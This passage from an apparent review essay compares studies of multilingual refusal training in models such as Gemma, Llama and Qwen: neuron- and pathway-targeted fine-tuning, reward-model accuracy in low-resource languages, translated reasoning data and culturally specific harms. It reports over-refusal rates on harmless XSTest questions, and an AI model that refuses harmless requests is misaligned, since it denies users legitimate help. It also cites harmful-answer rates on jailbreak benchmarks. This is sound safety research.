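The studies disagree about how much refusal depends on the shared neurons. In the attention layers, these neurons account for a fairly small part of the effect of disabling the whole set, although Zhang and colleagues describe the two losses as comparable. In Qwen's feed-forward layers, disabling the shared neurons did more damage than disabling the whole pathway that contains them. This could happen if the remaining neurons partly work against refusal, but it also shows that the effects of disabling neurons aren't simply additive.

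As a control, Miao and colleagues disabled other Qwen neurons with similar importance and activity but without the links between layers. This raised harmful answers by 9.3 points on AdvBench and hardly at all on MultiJail, whereas disabling the pathway neurons raised them by 61.1 and 36.4 points. So the links seem to identify something that importance scores miss.

### Training half a percent of the model

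Both teams next fine-tuned their models on harmful requests and refusals in English and several other languages, changing only the neurons they had found for English. This meant training 0.51–0.57% of the parameters in the neuron study and 0.46–0.71% in the pathway study. The table gives the average percentage of harmful answers on MultiJail.

| Study and model | Before | Random neurons trained | All parameters trained | Selected neurons trained |
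|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, Gemma 2 9B | 10.9 | 5.1 | 8.8 | 1.6 |
| Neurons, Llama 3.1 8B | 31.5 | 13.1 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Neurons, Qwen3 8B | 19.9 | 19.5 | 9.3 | 8.8 |
| Pathways, Gemma 2 9B | 10.9 | 9.6 | 8.7 | 2.5 |
| Pathways, Llama 3.1 8B | 31.9 | 9.0 | 8.9 | 5.0 |
| Pathways, Qwen3 8B | 28.1 | 26.9 | 24.5 | 8.3 |

Training the selected neurons always worked best, but its advantage over training random neurons varied widely. In the pathway study, training random neurons produced about 85% of the improvement in Llama, so most of the benefit there came from the examples and not from the choice of neurons. In Qwen, training random neurons produced almost no improvement.

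The pathway method cut Llama's rate of unsafe answers on MultiJail from 49.5% to 10.8% in Bengali and from 37.8% to 5.7% in Swahili. Miao and colleagues compare this with DPO and MPO, but their figures for those methods are identical to those of Zhao and colleagues. If they copied the figures, the comparison may mix different judging procedures, since Zhao and colleagues counted irrelevant answers as unsafe. The judging is also less certain in Bengali and Swahili, where Miao and colleagues' two judge models agreed on only 67% and 65% of answers, compared with 97% in English.

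The clearest benefit of training so few parameters is that the model keeps its other abilities. When Zhang and colleagues trained all of Gemma's parameters on the safety examples, its score on a knowledge test fell from 79.0% to 12.9%. When they trained only the safety neurons, the score was 79.4%. Over-refusal also stayed low in the pathway study. On XSTest's harmless questions, refusals fell from 0.8% to 0.4% in Gemma and from 6.4% to 4.0% in Llama, but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen. XSTest is in English, so these figures don't show how the models handle harmless Bengali questions that sound dangerous.

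### English examples alone or with translations

In both studies, the researchers also trained the selected neurons on English examples alone. Of the experiments with these methods, this comes closest to testing whether English safety data is enough. Each cell in the table gives the average harmful-answer rate in percent before training, after training on English alone, and after training on English with translations.

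| Study and model | AdvBench, translated | MultiJail |
|---|---|---|
| Pathways, Gemma 2 9B | 3.8 / 1.2 / 0.2 | 12.3 / 3.9 / 2.3 |
| Pathways, Qwen3 8B | 22.8 / 5.9 / 1.8 | 15.2 / 23.4 / 8.3 |
| Neurons, Gemma 2 9B | 7.8 / 42.9 / 0.3 | 10.9 / 23.5 / 1.6 |
| Neurons, Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2 / 7.2 / 0.2 | 31.5 / 11.0 / 2.2 |
| Neurons, Qwen3 8B | 15.6 / 12.2 / 1.1 | 19.9 / 21.7 / 8.8 |

Miao and colleagues conclude that English data contains useful safety knowledge, but that this knowledge doesn't reach other languages reliably without examples in those languages. In three of the four comparisons in the pathway study, English examples alone still achieved 73% to 84% of the improvement from the joint data. They did poorly only for Qwen on MultiJail, where the rate apparently rose from 15.2% to 23.4%.

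Even that rise is uncertain, because the same paper elsewhere lists a MultiJail rate of 28.1% for the untrained Qwen. The rate after joint training is 8.3% in both places. If 28.1% is the right starting point, English training lowered the rate by about five points, much less than joint training did.

In the neuron study, training Gemma on English refusals raised its harmful-answer rate from 7.8% to 42.9%, whereas similar training in the feed-forward layers lowered it. Refusal training should reduce harmful answers, so the training may have damaged Gemma in some other way. The effect of English data seems to depend heavily on the model and on which parts of it the training can change.

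A short calculation in the pathway paper helps to explain why English examples might be unreliable. The gradient of an example shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the model's error on it. Let g₁ be the gradient for English refusals and g₂ the one for Zulu refusals, both restricted to the shared neurons. After one small training step of size η, in which the Zulu examples have weight α, the error on Zulu changes by roughly

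−η (g₁·g₂ + α|g₂|²).

The second term in the brackets can't be negative, so Zulu examples always help at first. English examples help only if g₁·g₂ is positive, meaning that training on the two languages would change the shared neurons in similar ways. If it is negative, English training makes the model worse in Zulu. The calculation would hold for almost any skill, and it doesn't explain why g₁·g₂ is positive in one model and negative in another.

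As with the RefusEU mixes, the joint data is probably several times as large as the English data, and none of the comparisons includes a run with the same number of additional English examples.

Refusals can improve in a language even when the training data has no examples in it. When Miao and colleagues left one language out of the joint data, Gemma's harmful-answer rate on MultiJail still fell in that language, from 13.0% to 7.3% in Bengali, 10.2% to 1.9% in Korean and 13.7% to 2.9% in Nepali. Zhang and colleagues found that Llama's harmful answers in Bengali dropped by roughly four fifths without any Bengali examples. The problem with English-only data may therefore be its lack of variety. Examples in several languages make English wording a poor guide to when to refuse, as the toy model would predict, and this could also help with languages outside the training data. But multilingual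 examples would also help a model that refused less often because it understood those languages badly.

### When the grader can't tell good answers from bad

The methods above train a model on prepared answers, while reinforcement learning usually relies on a reward model, a separate model that scores the answers the trained model generates.

In *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) state that reward models pick the better of two answers 63–66% of the time in high-resource languages but only 49–50% of the time in low-resource ones. They conclude that safety training after pretraining can't work properly in low-resource languages. They acknowledge that the figures come mainly from Shen and colleagues' 2024 experiments on Llama 2, and they call for independent replication.

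Shen and colleagues' grader learned from as many Hausa comparisons as English ones, so a shortage of Hausa grading data can't explain why it failed in Hausa. Bad translations could, if they blurred the difference between the good answer and the bad one. Because the grader was trained on both languages, the study doesn't measure how well a grader trained only on English would do in Hausa. Lucas and colleagues say that their explanation would be refuted if a grader trained only on high-resource data were highly accurate in low-resource languages.

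A weak grader harms only the methods that depend on one, and supervised fine-tuning, DPO and MPO do not. MPO's results in Bengali suggest that safety training after pretraining can still achieve a lot in a low-resource language.

Lucas and colleagues also tested 20 safety classifiers on 50 dialects of English, which removes translation as a source of error. The classifiers averaged 82.8% accuracy in standard American English and 67.1% across the dialects. Fine-tuning on dialect examples raised accuracy to 97.4% and reduced the gap to at most 0.2 points, though the classifiers still missed more harmful content in six of the dialects. Lucas and colleagues emphasise those six as a sign that pretraining limits what later training can fix. It seems to me more important that the overall gap nearly disappeared, which suggests that it came largely from the examples used for fine-tuning.

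### The language of written reasoning

Safety examples for reasoning models contain a request, written reasoning and a reply. If a developer translates only the requests, the model learns to reason about harm in English.

*Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”* (Al Sahili, 2026), a five-week project for the training organisation BlueDot, varied this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reasons in the user's language. It started from STAR-1, a set of about 1,000 English safety examples with reasoning. The table shows the average percentage of answers that a Llama 3 judge labelled safe across English, Thai, Spanish, French and Hindi, on two sets of harmful requests.

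| Training data | StrongREJECT | JBB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4 | 57.0 |
| English only | 66.0 | 75.4 |
| Translated requests, English reasoning | 80.5 | 83.2 |
| Translated requests, translated reasoning | 82.6 | 84.2 |

Translating the requests added 14.5 and 7.8 points, while translating the reasoning, the step whose value Al Sahili stresses, added only 2.1 and 1.0. The study used one small model and an automatic judge, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The larger ones may partly reflect extra data, if the translated sets contained a copy of the examples for each language.

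The model trained with translated reasoning also often did better on English requests than the English-only model. English-only training may have encouraged the model to rely on English wording, which examples in other languages would discourage. But more examples of any kind might have had the same effect. The small benefit from translated reasoning is consistent with the results for Sarvam-30B, which reasons in Latin letters whatever the language of the request and still has a language gap.

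### Exporting English ideas of harm

All these methods take requests that English speakers consider harmful and teach the model to refuse them in other languages. Zhang and colleagues warn that using English neurons as the anchor risks imposing "anglocentric safety norms" on other cultures. They defend the choice for weapons, self-harm and extreme violence, which most cultures treat as dangerous.

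The defence is weaker for insults, politics and religion. Lucas and colleagues cite caste-based slurs in South Asia as an example of harm that English-trained systems often miss. They also argue that such systems may mistake questions about religious practice in Muslim-majority countries for extremism. A model could match its English behaviour perfectly in Hindi and still make both kinds of mistake. Translated versions of AdvBench or MultiJail would not reveal either kind.

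Lucas and colleagues propose common rules for the gravest harms and would let local communities decide what else counts as harmful. They also want developers to publish false refusal rates for each language alongside harmful-answer rates, with fluent speakers checking the labels. If communities set some of the rules, developers using a method such as MPO would have to choose the preferred answer to some requests separately in each language, because the English model's refusal would sometimes be wrong to copy.
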